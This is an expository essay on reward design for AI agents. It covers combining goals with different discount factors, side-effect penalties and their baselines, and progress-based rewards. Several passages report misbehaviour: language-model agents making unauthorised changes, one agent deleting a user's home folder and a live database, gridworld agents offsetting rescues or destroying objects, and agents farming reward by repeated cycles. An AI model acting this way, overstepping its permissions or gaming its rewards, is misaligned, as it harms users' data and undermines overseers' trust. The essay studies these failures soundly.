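Someone with present bias breaks their plans because they discount delay unevenly. An agent that discounts each of its goals at a steady rate can break its plans in the same way if the rates differ. Pitis illustrates this with an agent that spends each day on either play or work. A day of play earns 0.5 towards a goal with a discount factor of 0.5, and a day of work earns 0.3 towards a goal with a discount factor of 0.9. The agent adds the values of the two goals with equal weight.

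| Plan | Value to the play goal | Value to the work goal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Always work | 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Play once, then work | 0.50 | 2.70 | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then work | 0.75 | 2.43 | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow on. But tomorrow the agent will face the same options, and if it adds up the values in the same way, it will again prefer to play that day and start work the next. It therefore plays forever and gets 1.00, the lowest total in the table.

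Even an agent that foresees it will never start work should still play today by its present standard, because today's choice has no effect on what it can do tomorrow, and with equal weights a day of play is worth 0.5 and a day of work only 0.3.

### Why no Markov reward can combine the two goals

Pitis sets three requirements for an agent that combines several goals. The agent must rank its options by expected utility, as it would for any one of the goals alone. It must also be dynamically consistent, and it must satisfy Pareto indifference, which means that if two options are equally good under every goal, the agent ranks them equally. Pitis proves that if the goals have Markov rewards and different discount factors, an agent that gives weight to more than one of them can't meet these requirements with a Markov reward of its own.

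The proof starts from the economist John Harsanyi's 1955 theorem about groups of people. Applied to goals, the theorem implies that expected utility and Pareto indifference together require the agent's utility to be a weighted sum of its goals' utilities. On the first day in the example, the agent ranks plans by $u_{\text{play}} + u_{\text{work}}$.

Now suppose the agent plays for a day. From the first day's point of view, whatever it does afterwards arrives one day late, so the first day's ranking of the possible continuations is

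$$0.5\,u_{\text{play}} + 0.9\,u_{\text{work}}$$

Dynamic consistency requires the agent to keep this ranking on the second day. But the world looks the same on the second day as on the first, so an agent with a Markov reward has to go back to ranking plans by $u_{\text{play}} + u_{\text{work}}$. The two rankings disagree about whether to play once more before working. To make them agree in general, a single discount factor γ would have to satisfy

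$$w_i\,\gamma_i = \gamma\, w_i \quad \text{for every goal } i$$

where $w_i$ is the weight of goal $i$ and $\gamma_i$ its discount factor. Every goal with a weight above zero would then need the same discount factor.

Economists had found a similar problem in groups. Jackson and Yariv (2015), in *Collective dynamic choice*, studied people with different discount factors who share one stream of consumption. They proved that any Pareto-efficient way of combining their preferences is time-inconsistent unless one person decides everything. Zuber (2011), in *The aggregation of preferences*, found that a group can respect its members' unanimous preferences, ignore the past and keep its plans all at once only under strict conditions that real preferences are unlikely to meet.

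### Weights that change every day

Pitis's repair is to multiply each goal's weight by that goal's own discount factor at every step:

$$w_i(t+1) = \gamma_i\, w_i(t)$$

After one day of play, the weights are 0.5 for play and 0.9 for work. Working from then on is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.70, while playing one more day and then working is worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 2.7 = 2.68, so the agent starts work as planned. The gap is wider the next day, when the two values are 2.43 and 2.31.

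This is another case of state augmentation, with one stored weight per goal. If the discount factors never change, the agent can instead calculate the weights from the number of days that have passed. It needs to store them if a goal's discount factor depends on what the agent does. If the agent restarts and resets its weights to 1, it will take another day off.

The designer still has to choose the agent's overall discount factor. Multiplying all the weights by the same number doesn't change any decision, so the designer can hold the weight on work at 1, use an overall factor of 0.9 and shrink only the weight on play. Alcalá (2016), in *On the time consistency of collective preferences*, scales the weights so that they always add up to 1, which makes the overall factor a weighted average of the individual ones. In the example, this average rises from 0.70 on the first day to 0.76 and 0.81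 on the next two, and approaches 0.9.

Millner and Heal (2018), in *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*, had derived the same rule for groups in reply to Jackson and Yariv. They pointed out that Jackson and Yariv's proof assumes a group applies one rule at every date. A group whose rule can change over time can take account of all its members and still keep its plans. They also cite a 2014 analysis of household spending in which Adams and colleagues strongly rejected a model with fixed weights and a common discount factor but found considerable support for one whose weights change in this way.

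### Two owners and a hotel

Memory can be necessary even when two people want exactly the same thing. Bahmani, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences*, describe a hotel that earns each of its owners, Alice and Bob, 3 million dollars a year. They can expand it at a one-time cost of 1 million each, after which each will earn 6 million a year. Alice's discount factor is 2/3 and Bob's is 1/3. An agent acting for both adds up their discounted earnings, in millions:

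| When the hotel expands | Alice | Bob | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| At once | 11.00 | 2.00 | 13.00 |
| After one year | 10.33 | 3.67 | 14.00 |
| After two years | 9.89 | 4.22 | 14.11 |
| After three years | 9.59 | 4.41 | 14.00 |
| Never | 9.00 | 4.50 | 13.50 |

Alice wants to expand immediately, Bob never wants to expand, and the best compromise is to expand after two years. By then Alice's weight is four times Bob's, so the agent expands. An agent that reset the weights to equal every year would never expand, because expanding immediately always has the lowest total in the table. An agent without memory can do a little better by deciding at random each year, which can raise the total to 13.67.

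Bahmani and colleagues proved that the best plan never needs more memory than a count of the steps so far. They also gave an algorithm that finds that plan efficiently, provided that the discount factors aren't too close together. Finding the best plan that uses no memory is NP-hard, so no efficient method for all cases is known or expected. A designer who leaves out the counter for simplicity therefore gets a worse plan that is also harder to compute.

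### The first day's preferences rule forever

The drawback of this repair is that the agent acts forever on the preferences of the first period. In the play and work example, the weight on play relative to work shrinks each day to 5/9 of what it was the day before. After ten days, play counts for about 0.3% as much as work. The agent will never give the person it serves another day off, even if they enjoy days off as much as ever. In general, Bahmani and colleagues show that the most patient person eventually decides everything, and the others only break ties.

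Whether this is unfair depends on who was there at the start. Millner and Heal imagine twins, the impatient Ada and the patient Bertha, who inherit a fortune. A planner divides it equally. Ten years later, Ada has spent most of her half and Bertha has saved much of hers. A planner who applies the same rule at every date would divide the remaining money equally again, giving some of Bertha's savings to Ada. Most people would think that wrong. A planner who updates the weights would let Bertha keep her savings.

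Millner and Heal also prove that the planner with changing weights makes the same choices as one who keeps the weights fixed and counts each twin's satisfaction over the whole period from the inheritance onward, including the part already past. On this view, Ada keeps her influence but has already had much of her share of the satisfaction.

That defence doesn't work for people who arrive later. In Millner and Heal's other example, a country discovers an oil deposit that will last for generations, and each generation's citizens disagree about how much to leave for their descendants. Millner and Heal expect each generation to decide afresh, based on its own members' opinions, though they don't claim that this is right. If an AI system managed the oil with updated weights, it would carry out the first generation's wishes, and increasingly those of its most patient members. Later generations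 might welcome that patience because it would leave them more oil. But they would also be bound by the founders' other preferences, such as what to spend the money on, without having had a say.

### Letting old preferences fade

Pitis suggests a compromise called historical discounting, in which the preferences of earlier periods gradually lose their influence. In a simple version, each new day adds a weight of 1 to both goals, and the weights from earlier days shrink by an extra factor η:

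$$w_i(t+1) = 1 + \eta\,\gamma_i\, w_i(t)$$

At η = 0 only today's preferences count, and at η = 1 the preferences from every past day also count in full. The agent works on any day when the weight on work is more than 5/3 times the weight on play.

| Rule | What the agent does | Value as judged on the first day |
|---|---|---|
| First day's preferences only | Plays for 1 day, then works | 3.20 |
| η = 1 | Plays for 3 days, then works | 3.06 |
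| η = 0.8 | Plays for 4 days, then works | 2.91 |
| η = 0.5 | Plays forever | 1.00 |

So fading brings back some of the procrastination, and if η is 2/3 or less, the agent never starts work. The designer has to decide how much plan-breaking to accept in return for letting later preferences count. There is little reason to accept any for a single user with stable tastes, but there is much more reason if the agent serves a changing population, because the people whose plans it breaks may no longer be the people it serves.

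### Taking turns

An agent can also serve several people by satisfying different people at different times. Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith (2024) call this temporal pluralism in *Pluralistic Alignment Over Time*. Their example is an AI assistant that books restaurants for five friends with different tastes. After every ten dinners, it counts how often each friend has had their favourite kind of food, and its score is the product of all these counts. If each friend has had their favourite twice in the first ten dinners, the product so far is 32. If one friend has had theirs six times and the others once each, it is 6.

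If none of the first ten dinners suited one friend, the score is zero, and no later dinner can raise it. An assistant judged only on the final counts could make that friend wait for months and then catch up. More frequent checks shorten the time anyone can be left waiting, but checking after every dinner would make a good score impossible, because one dinner can't suit five different tastes.

The assistant needs to remember the counts, which keep growing. *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons* (2025) shows that if an agent keeps a full total of what each person has received, the number of possible states grows without limit. If the agent gives past benefits less weight over time, the totals stay within fixed bounds. For example, if a person can receive at most 1 unit per step and the total loses 10% each step, it never exceeds 10.

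### Other ways out

Under Pitis's theorem, the designer can give up one of the requirements instead of adding memory, for example by weakening the Pareto condition. *Decreasing Impatience* (2021) requires the group to respect unanimous opinions only about single rewards on given dates, and finds that a consistent group must then use a geometric mean of its members' discount factors. If the hotel's owners have equal influence, this mean is about 0.47. The agent needs no memory and keeps its plans, but it never expands, because expanding is worthwhile only if the factor is above 4/7 (about 0.57).

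| What the owners give up | What the agent does | Total for both owners |
|---|---|---|
| A reward without memory | Expands after two years | 14.11 |
| Keeping to plans, with equal weights every year | Never expands | 13.50 |
| Unanimity about whole sequences | Never expands | 13.50 |
| Bob's say in the decision | Expands at once | 13.00 |

The owners could also give up discounted expected utility. *Monotone additive statistics* (2021) considers groups that choose between lotteries over the date of a reward. If such a group respects unanimity and maximises expected discounted utility, its preferences must be identical to those of one member. The group can avoid this by asking each member which certain date would be as good as the lottery, then averaging the answers. Suppose a reward will arrive either today or in ten days, with equal probability. Someone with a daily discount factor of 0.5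 finds this as good as a certain delay of 1.0 days, and someone with a factor of 0.9 finds it as good as 3.7 days, so the group treats it as a delay of about 2.4 days. The group still applies a single rule to all dates, but the result covers only the timing of rewards, and an agent with a varied job has to decide much more than that.

Finally, the designer could give every goal the same discount factor. That removes the conflict over time, but Skalse and Abate prove in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that a Markov reward can then combine the goals only as a weighted sum. Suppose an agent gives each day's computing time to one of two teams and wants the worse-off team to do as well as possible. The right choice today may depend on how much time each team has already had, which the state would have to record.

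The same difficulty arises when an agent with a single goal should avoid risk. A designer may prefer a policy that reliably earns 5 to one that earns 11 half the time and nothing otherwise, although the second earns 5.5 on average. Whether a gamble is worth taking can depend on how much the agent has earned so far. Skalse and Abate prove that for discount factors of at least 0.5, no standard formula for risk aversion over the total reward can be rewritten as a Markov reward. They also consider instructions that the agent must always remain able to do something, such as return to the starting state. A designer who knows the environment can work out which states allow a return and write a Markov reward for this instruction, but no single reward works in every environment.

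## Does scoring the path prevent irreversible side effects?

An agent that must always be able to return to its starting state can't do anything irreversible, but some irreversible actions are worth taking. In 1974, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, worked out how much a decision-maker should give up to keep an option open in choices such as whether to build on unspoilt land.

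### The value of waiting

Suppose an agent can delete an archive today, which saves 3, or tomorrow, which saves 2. No backup exists. By tomorrow the company will know whether it needs the archive. The archive is worth 10 if the company needs it, which has probability 0.25, and nothing otherwise.

| Plan | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Delete today | 3 |
| Keep the archive for ever | 0.25 × 10 = 2.5 |
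| Delete tomorrow, whatever the news | 2 |
| Wait, then decide | 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 2 = 4 |

An agent that ignores tomorrow's news values deleting the archive at 3 and waiting at 2.5, so it deletes the archive. Expecting the news raises the value of waiting to 4, which makes waiting the better choice. Economists call this increase of 1.5 the quasi-option value. Henry showed that people who replace uncertain values with their averages choose the irreversible option too often.

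Every number in the table depends only on the outcome, meaning the money saved and whether the company has the archive if it needs it. An outcome objective can therefore give an agent a reason to avoid irreversible actions, even if the agent doesn't care about the past, as long as it expects to learn more.

Irreversibility is also a matter of degree. If the company could restore the archive at a cost of $c$, deleting it today and restoring it when needed would be worth 3 + 0.25 × (10 − $c$), which is more than 4 when $c$ is less than 6.

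The calculation works only if the objective includes the value of the archive. An agent rewarded only for disk space will delete the archive today, because 3 is more than 2. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) made this a research problem in AI. An agent whose objective covers only one part of the environment may do great damage to the rest for a tiny gain. Designers can't list everything an agent should leave alone, so researchers looked for a penalty that would cover side effects in general.

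### Penalties for lost options

Researchers proposed three such measures between 2018 and 2020. The basic form subtracts a penalty from the task reward at each step:

$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta\, d(s_{t+1};\, s'_{t+1})$$

Here $s'$ is the baseline state that the designer compares with the actual state. The deviation $d$ measures how far apart the two are, and β sets the penalty's weight.

The simplest measure of deviation is whether the agent can still return to the baseline state. This measure fails in a test from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), in which an agent moves one square at a time on a small board. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal and loses 1 per step, and a box blocks its way. The shortest path pushes the box into a corner, where it stays permanently. A slightly longer path pushes it to the right, and the agent can push it back later.

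But pushing the box back leaves the agent on the other side of it, so neither path lets the agent restore the exact starting state. The penalty is the same for both paths, and the agent takes the shorter one. For the same reason, the penalty for breaking a hundred vases would be no larger than the penalty for breaking one.

**Relative reachability** counts how many states the agent can no longer reach. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, defined it as

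$$d_{RR}(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{s \in S} \max\big(R(s'_t; s) - R(s_t; s),\, 0\big)$$

where $R(x; y)$ is 1 if the agent is already at $y$, shrinks by a constant factor for each step it needs to get there from $x$, and is 0 if it can't get there. Suppose the disk has four possible states, depending on whether the archive and the cache are present, and set the factor to 1 so that distance doesn't matter. The agent can always recreate the cache, so clearing it costs nothing. Deleting the archive puts two of the four states out of reach, for a penalty of ½. In the box test, agents with this penalty took the longer path.

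Counting reachable states also has a flaw, because each further loss adds less to the penalty. If the disk holds many archives, deleting one removes half of the reachable states, and deleting another removes half of those that remain. The penalty rises by 0.5, then by 0.25, and the tenth deletion adds about 0.001. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some states more weight, but then someone has to decide which states matter.

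**Attainable utility preservation** replaces states with goals. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, gave the agent a set of auxiliary reward functions $R_i$, which it doesn't pursue but should remain able to pursue:

$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\, \frac{\sum_i |Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

$Q_i(s,a)$ is the most reward the agent could get on goal $i$ after taking action $a$, and ∅ means doing nothing. Suppose one auxiliary goal needs the archive and another needs free space. If the agent does nothing, it could get 10 on the first goal and 4 on the second. If it deletes the archive, it could get 0 and 5, so the penalty is 11/14. If it clears the cache, it could get 10 and 5, so the penalty is 1/14. With a penalty strength of λ = 1 (this λ is unrelated to loss aversion) and a task reward of 0.5 for either action,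 deleting the archive is worth −0.29 and clearing the cache is worth 0.43.

The measure penalizes clearing the cache, even though this makes the second goal easier, because it counts gains as well as losses. Turner and colleagues designed it this way partly so that an agent couldn't escape a shutdown without a penalty.

They drew the auxiliary goals at random, 30 by default, and found that as few as five could be enough. Broken equipment makes many different goals harder to achieve, so an agent that preserves its ability to pursue a few random goals will often also preserve its ability to pursue the one its designers forgot. But when λ was above 1, the agent never completed its task by reaching the goal square, because doing so ended the episode and made every auxiliary goal unattainable.

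**The future-task method** pays the agent for what it could still do afterwards. In Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, the extra reward for finishing the current task in state $s$ is

$$\beta \sum_i p_i\, V_i(s), \qquad V_i(s) = E\big[\gamma^{N_i(s)}\big]$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability that someone will later ask for task $i$, and $N_i(s)$ is the number of steps that task would take from state $s$. At each step before the end, the agent gets the same sum multiplied by 1 − γ. An agent that has deleted the archive gets nothing for any future task that needs it.

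This reward has an unwanted effect, because the agent also gains by stopping other people from using things up. The repair is to run an imaginary second agent that follows a default policy, such as doing nothing, and to give credit only for tasks that this agent could do as well. Without randomness, the value of a future task becomes

$$V_i(s, s') = \min\big(V_i(s),\, V_i(s')\big)$$

where $s'$ is the state of the imaginary agent. This creates the same incentives as relative reachability. The table gives the number of incidents per episode when the agents calculated the rewards exactly.

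| Extra reward | Takes a diner's sushi | Breaks a vase | Traps the box | Traps boxes while collecting coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| For being able to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| For future tasks | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| For future tasks, with the default policy | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The exact method ran out of memory on a version of the coin game with three boxes. An agent that used a neural network to approximate the reward could handle this version and trapped about one box per episode, compared with three for an agent without the extra reward.

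### Compared with what?

The baseline matters as much as the measure. Researchers have mainly used three baselines, and each can make an agent do something its designers would strongly object to.

If the baseline is the starting state, which is the obvious choice, an agent can be penalized for changes that would happen even if it did nothing. In the sushi test, a conveyor belt carries a dish to a hungry customer, and once the customer eats it, the agent can never return to a state where the dish exists. With this baseline, agents with relative reachability or attainable utility penalties took the dish off the belt, even though they could have reached their goal in the same number of steps without touching it.

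A designer can instead compare the world with how it would be if the agent had never acted. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent leaves it alone. But suppose the belt carries a vase, and the agent gets a reward of 50 for saving it from falling off the end. Without the agent, the vase would have broken, so an intact vase counts as a deviation at every later step. If the penalty is 2 per step and 15 steps remain, leaving the vase safe adds up to a penalty of 30. The agent therefore collects its reward and then puts the vase back on the belt to break, a behavior researchers call offsetting.

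Turner and colleagues avoided offsetting with the stepwise inaction baseline, which compares the agent's latest action only with what would have happened if the agent had skipped it. The agent is then penalized once for saving the vase and gains nothing by putting it back. In their five gridworlds, the full method with this baseline behaved correctly every time. The versions with the other two baselines each failed at least one test.

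The stepwise baseline has trouble with delayed harm. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still intact a moment later, and by the time it lands, doing nothing would no longer save it. The usual remedy is to simulate what happens next with and without the action, and to penalize the agent immediately for the predicted damage. Krakovna and colleagues showed in 2020 that this isn't enough. In their example, an agent on its way to a shop opens the front door, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door behind it. The agent is penalized for the vase when it opens the door. After that, the vase would break by default, so the agent gets no reward for closing the door and leaves it open.

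All three failures could occur on the company's disk:

| Baseline | Situation | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| The disk as the agent found it | A colleague deletes their own old draft | Blocks the deletion |
| The disk if the agent had never acted | The agent's task is to save an archive from tonight's automatic purge | Saves it, collects the reward and puts it back in the queue |
| The disk if the agent had skipped its last action | The agent unlocks a folder to copy a file, and a nightly clean-up wipes unlocked folders | Leaves the folder unlocked |

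Krakovna and colleagues had adopted the stepwise baseline in a 2019 revision of their work on relative reachability. But after the door example, they recommended comparing with inaction from the start and using the task reward to prevent harmful offsetting. An agent rewarded at every step when the vase is safe has a reason to keep it safe.

Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, doubted that this would work in general. A reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also outweigh real side effects, many tasks have no clear moment of completion, and an agent that keeps receiving reward after it has finished has a reason to avoid being switched off. They concluded that offsetting remained unsolved, because closing the door and smashing the rescued vase both undo an earlier action, and no available baseline distinguished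 them.

Doing nothing is also a poor standard of comparison for some jobs. A self-driving car that does nothing on a motorway will crash and spill any coffee on board, so an agent judged against that outcome could spill coffee over the seats without penalty. In a chaotic environment, any action may lead to a very different future, including different weather. Lindner and colleagues point out that this problem gets worse as the agent gets better at predicting, since an agent that foresees every consequence of moving will find that moving has an enormous impact.

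### What the trajectory leaves out

The baselines that avoid interference compare what happened with a counterfactual. A trajectory records only what happened, so it can't supply the counterfactual.

Suppose an agent renames a folder on each of two disks, and a minute later the archive on each disk disappears. On the first disk, a scheduled purge would have removed the archive anyway. On the second, renaming the folder broke the setting that protected the archive. The files and running jobs follow the same course on both disks, so any trajectory objective defined over them gives both disks the same score. A penalty with an inaction baseline is zero on the first disk and positive on the second. Adding the purge schedule to the state would distinguish the disks, but the designer would still have to know what the schedule would have done.

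A designer who fully understands a single environment can work out the comparison beforehand. The formula for attainable utility preservation gives a number for each state and action, so once the values $Q_i$ are known, it is an ordinary Markov reward, two levels below a rule about conduct. The hard part is the world model that supplies the $Q_i$, and a reward calculated for one disk may be wrong for another.

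Chance makes the comparison harder. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a person who walks into a room and knocks over a vase one time in ten. An agent shouldn't interfere on those occasions, and it shouldn't break the vase itself on the other nine. To judge the agent when a vase breaks, the designer needs to know whether the person would have knocked it over that time anyway. In a simulator, the designer can find out by rerunning the episode with the same random numbers and no agent, but this is impossible in a real office.

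Scoring the path can penalize a detour or an act that the designer thought to name, but it doesn't by itself give the agent a way to identify the other changes it caused.

### Effects that people want

A penalty on impact also treats welcome and unwelcome effects alike. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, tried to find out which effects people mind. If people have been living in a room full of fragile vases and none is broken, they have probably been taking care not to break them. The robot therefore treats the state it finds as evidence about the person who left it that way, whom they call Alice. It looks for the preferences θ that make the present state $s_0$ most likely, after summing over everything Alice might have done before:

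$$\theta^* = \arg\max_\theta \sum_{\text{possible pasts}} P(\text{past},\, s_0 \mid \theta)$$

The same reasoning applies to an archive that has survived on a crowded disk for five years. Suppose people who don't need an archive delete it with probability 0.2 each year, and people who need it never do. If the archive was equally likely to be needed or not needed at first, the probability that someone needs it now is 1/(1 + 0.8⁵), or about 75%.

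Shah and colleagues compared their robot with two others. One was penalised for changing any feature from its starting value, and the other was penalised using relative reachability with an inaction baseline. In the battery task, a toy train stops after ten steps unless someone gives it a new battery. Alice started with two batteries and has used one. She tells the robot to go to a purple door and doesn't mention the train, though she wants the train to keep running. Using up the last battery is irreversible, so both penalties discourage it, and the train stops. Shah and colleagues' robot, which reasoned about Alice, picked up the battery and stayed at the door, leaving only to take the battery to the train. Even when the instructions mentioned the train, the penalised robots succeeded only if the penalty was small.

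The penalty on changes did worse with another toy train, which could break. The robot destroyed it immediately so that its position would stop changing.

Inference from the present state can miss preferences that people's past actions didn't reveal. In one room, the vase stood far from any route Alice would have taken, so its survival was no evidence of her wishes. The robot walked straight through it, while both penalties protected it. Similarly, the presence of an archive in a folder that nobody has ever opened doesn't show whether people need it, because they would have left it there either way. The robot inferred preferences better when it didn't assume it knew where Alice had started. The method also relied on a correct model of the environment and on hand-chosen features, such as the number of broken vases.

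A penalty protects things that nobody has thought about, but it also blocks some useful changes. Inference permits those changes but can miss things that people never had occasion to protect. For an agent with access to a company's files, wrongly blocking a useful change is usually easier to put right than allowing a harmful one.

### Beyond the gridworld

Gridworlds have few states, and most of these tests involved one possible side effect each. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) instead used SafeLife, a game with billions of states in which patterns of cells grow and die by simple rules. The agent earns points for building or removing certain patterns, and it can destroy fragile green ones just by walking near them. Turner and colleagues used a single auxiliary goal, which a neural network derived from 100,000 steps of random exploration.

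| Task | Green cells disturbed, compared with no penalty | Task reward, compared with no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns | 28% | Higher |
| Build patterns among more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 111% |
| Remove patterns | About 75% | About the same |

One arbitrary goal protected a surprising amount, and the penalty sometimes improved performance on the main task too. But the penalty never eliminated the damage, the agents played the same levels they had trained on, and an agent with too strong a penalty stopped moving altogether. A cruder penalty on every changed cell led to less damage in levels where nothing moved by itself. When new cells appeared at random, though, the agent with that penalty wandered about and usually earned nothing.

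*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) measured how often agents built on language models make unauthorised changes. It tested 11 models on 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. The models included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, both since superseded. Each task came with a list of the changes the user had permitted, and a program checked every change the agent made against this list.

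The agents made at least one unauthorised change in 15.2% of all runs, and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the goal. Many of these runs began with an ambiguous request. A user might ask the agent to forward an email from Alice when two emails fit, and the agent would pick one instead of asking. Without the ambiguous tasks, the share of successful runs with an unauthorised change falls to 4.1%. The rate for individual models ranged from 5.5% to 25.9%. Unauthorised changes were about twice as common when the records were linked, as in a recurring meeting or a customer's email with a matching ticket.

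These figures measure disobedience more than damage, since an unwanted comment on a ticket is easy to delete. A sent email is harder to undo, and in 7.6% of runs an unauthorised change reached someone outside the organisation. The benchmark shows how scoring a trajectory can catch side effects without a baseline. People listed in advance what each task allowed, so the program did not have to work out what would have happened otherwise. Someone has to write such a list for every task, and three human reviewers did not always agree on what it should contain.

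When the three models tested were instructed to ask for confirmation before making changes, they made 52% to 71% fewer unauthorised changes but completed 13 to 17 percentage points fewer tasks. This is the quasi-option value problem again, since asking keeps options open but takes time. Whether asking is worth the delay depends on how much harm a mistake would do.

The benchmark ignored actions that only read information. *Seen Is Set in Stone* (2026) examines cases where reading is irreversible because it prevents the agent from making a change it will need to make later. A download link that works only once is an everyday example. A list of forbidden deletions would not cover it, but a measure of lost options could if the agent knew how the link worked.

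There have also been serious losses outside the laboratory. OpenAI trains its coding models specifically to avoid destroying data, according to its documentation for GPT-5.3-Codex. Scores on the company's test of this rose from 0.66 for GPT-5-Codex to 0.88 for GPT-5.3-Codex, according to figures OwnYourAI reproduces. Yet in July 2026, users of a later model, GPT-5.6 Sol, reported large deletions. *The Agentic Blast Radius* (2026) describes one user who lost nearly every file on a Mac during a clean-up, and a developer who lost a live database when the agent ran destructive tests without being told to.

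According to nocode.tech, OpenAI warned before the release that the model could be too eager to finish a task and could treat anything not clearly prohibited as permitted. An impact penalty is meant to address this fault. But OpenAI said some of the files were lost because the model tried to set up a temporary folder by changing the setting that points to the user's home folder, and then deleted the real home folder by mistake. A penalty changes what an agent prefers, so it can prevent such an accident only if the agent foresees it. Lindner and colleagues count only harm that a perfect optimiser would still cause as a side effect, so their definition excludes these accidents.

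Tests of impact penalties on language-model agents are rare. In the closest one, Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, replaced the auxiliary goals of attainable utility preservation with scores from several weaker overseers, which can be smaller models. The penalty is the total difference between their scores for a proposed action and for a cautious default:

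$$\Delta(s,a) = \sum_i |q_i(s,a) - q_i(s,a_0)|$$

The weight on this penalty rises after each violation and falls after safe steps, so nobody has to guess the right strength for it. In tests on programming tasks and text adventure games, the violation rate came close to the target Overman and Bayati had set. But the method learns from violations after they happen, and its guarantee concerns their average rate over a long run, so it is little help if a single violation erases the company's records.

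For now, limiting what an agent can reach may protect files better than refining its objective. *The Agentic Blast Radius* found that every reported deletion by GPT-5.6 Sol happened with full access and no sandbox, a barrier that keeps an agent's commands away from the rest of the computer. The reports are anecdotes, and nobody knows how many people used each setting, but an agent can't delete files its commands can't reach. Backups also help because they make deletion reversible. If restoring the archive in the first example subtracted only 1 from the score, deleting it today would be worth 3 + 0.25 × 9 = 5.25, and the agent would have no reason to wait.

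## Can an agent gain by moving the point from which it is judged?

A reward for improvement measures change from an earlier level, which the agent may have set itself, whereas an impact penalty measures change from a baseline that the designer chooses. People often judge gains and losses against an earlier level, and developers now train AI agents with rewards for progress. Such an agent may be able to raise its score by changing that level instead of doing better work.

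### Up and down again

Suppose that at each step an agent earns 1 point for each gigabyte of free disk space gained since the previous step and loses λ points for each gigabyte lost. If it clears a 10-gigabyte cache and rebuilds it in a later step, it earns 10 − 10λ points in total and leaves the disk as it was.

| Weight on losses (λ) | Clearing the cache | Rebuilding it | Whole cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
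| 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 10 | −5 | 5 |
| 1 | 10 | −10 | 0 |
| 1.955 | 10 | −19.55 | −9.55 |

Rewards with λ = 0 have long led to unintended behaviour. In 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained a program to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for getting closer but did not penalise it for riding away, and it learned to ride in circles. Course slides from Brown University (2024) give the similar example of a robot footballer that earns points each time it gets the ball and can earn more that way than by scoring.

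At λ = 0.5, the agent gains 5 points per cycle and can repeat the cycle forever. A designer could build such an agent by accident by copying the preferences of a gain-seeking participant in Campos-Mercade and colleagues' experiments. At λ = 1.955, the average estimate for bets on money, the agent loses points each cycle.

At λ = 1 every loss cancels an equal gain, so the total depends only on the first and last levels. The reward for improvement is then an outcome objective paid in instalments. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, built a general method on this cancellation. It applies to reward shaping, in which a designer adds extra rewards to a task to speed up learning. Each state gets a number Φ, called its potential, and the extra reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ is

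$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Adding this reward never changes which policy is best for the original task. The γ is needed when the agent discounts future rewards. Without it, at γ = 0.9, clearing the cache adds 10 points and rebuilding it a step later subtracts 9, so an agent with another task would gain 1 point from an unnecessary detour. With it, clearing the cache adds 9 points and rebuilding it subtracts 10 × 0.9 = 9, so the detour gains nothing. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other change to the original reward, except rescaling it, can make a worse policy look best in some environment.

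Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization*, showed that, given the same experiences, this kind of shaping has exactly the same effect on learning as raising the agent's initial estimate of each state's value by Φ. The potential can guide where the agent looks, but the agent can't collect it more than once.

Developers use the same idea to train language-model agents. In *ProCredit*, Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026) rerun a task's acceptance checks after every turn and reward the agent with half the change in the share of checks passed. If a user wants one alarm moved and two others switched off, with one check for each, switching off one of those two adds 1/6 to the reward, and switching it back on subtracts 1/6. On AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks across many applications, the smallest model tested completed 71.5% of the standard tasks, compared with 67.5% for the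 best method that scored only the outcome. The lead almost disappeared for the largest model. Adding final progress to the score of the whole run did not reliably help, so the benefit came from crediting progress to the turn that made it.

### A reference point that adapts gradually

People don't get used to a new level at once. Let $x$ be the current level and ρ the reference point. At each step, the reference point closes a fraction $a$ of the gap when it is rising and a fraction $b$ when it is falling:

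$$\rho_{t+1} = \rho_t + \begin{cases} a\,(x_t - \rho_t) & \text{if } x_t \ge \rho_t \\ b\,(x_t - \rho_t) & \text{if } x_t < \rho_t \end{cases}$$

If the level jumps from 0 to 10 and stays there, the agent earns 10, then 10(1 − $a$), then 10(1 − $a$)², and so on, for a total of 10/$a$. If the level then drops back to 0 and stays there, the losses add up to 10λ/$b$. Without discounting, the full cycle earns

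$$\frac{10}{a} - \frac{10\lambda}{b}$$

which is positive whenever $b > \lambda a$. With λ = 2:

| Speed of rising ($a$) | Speed of falling ($b$) | Gains | Losses | Whole cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 20 | 40 | −20 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 40 | 40 | 0 |
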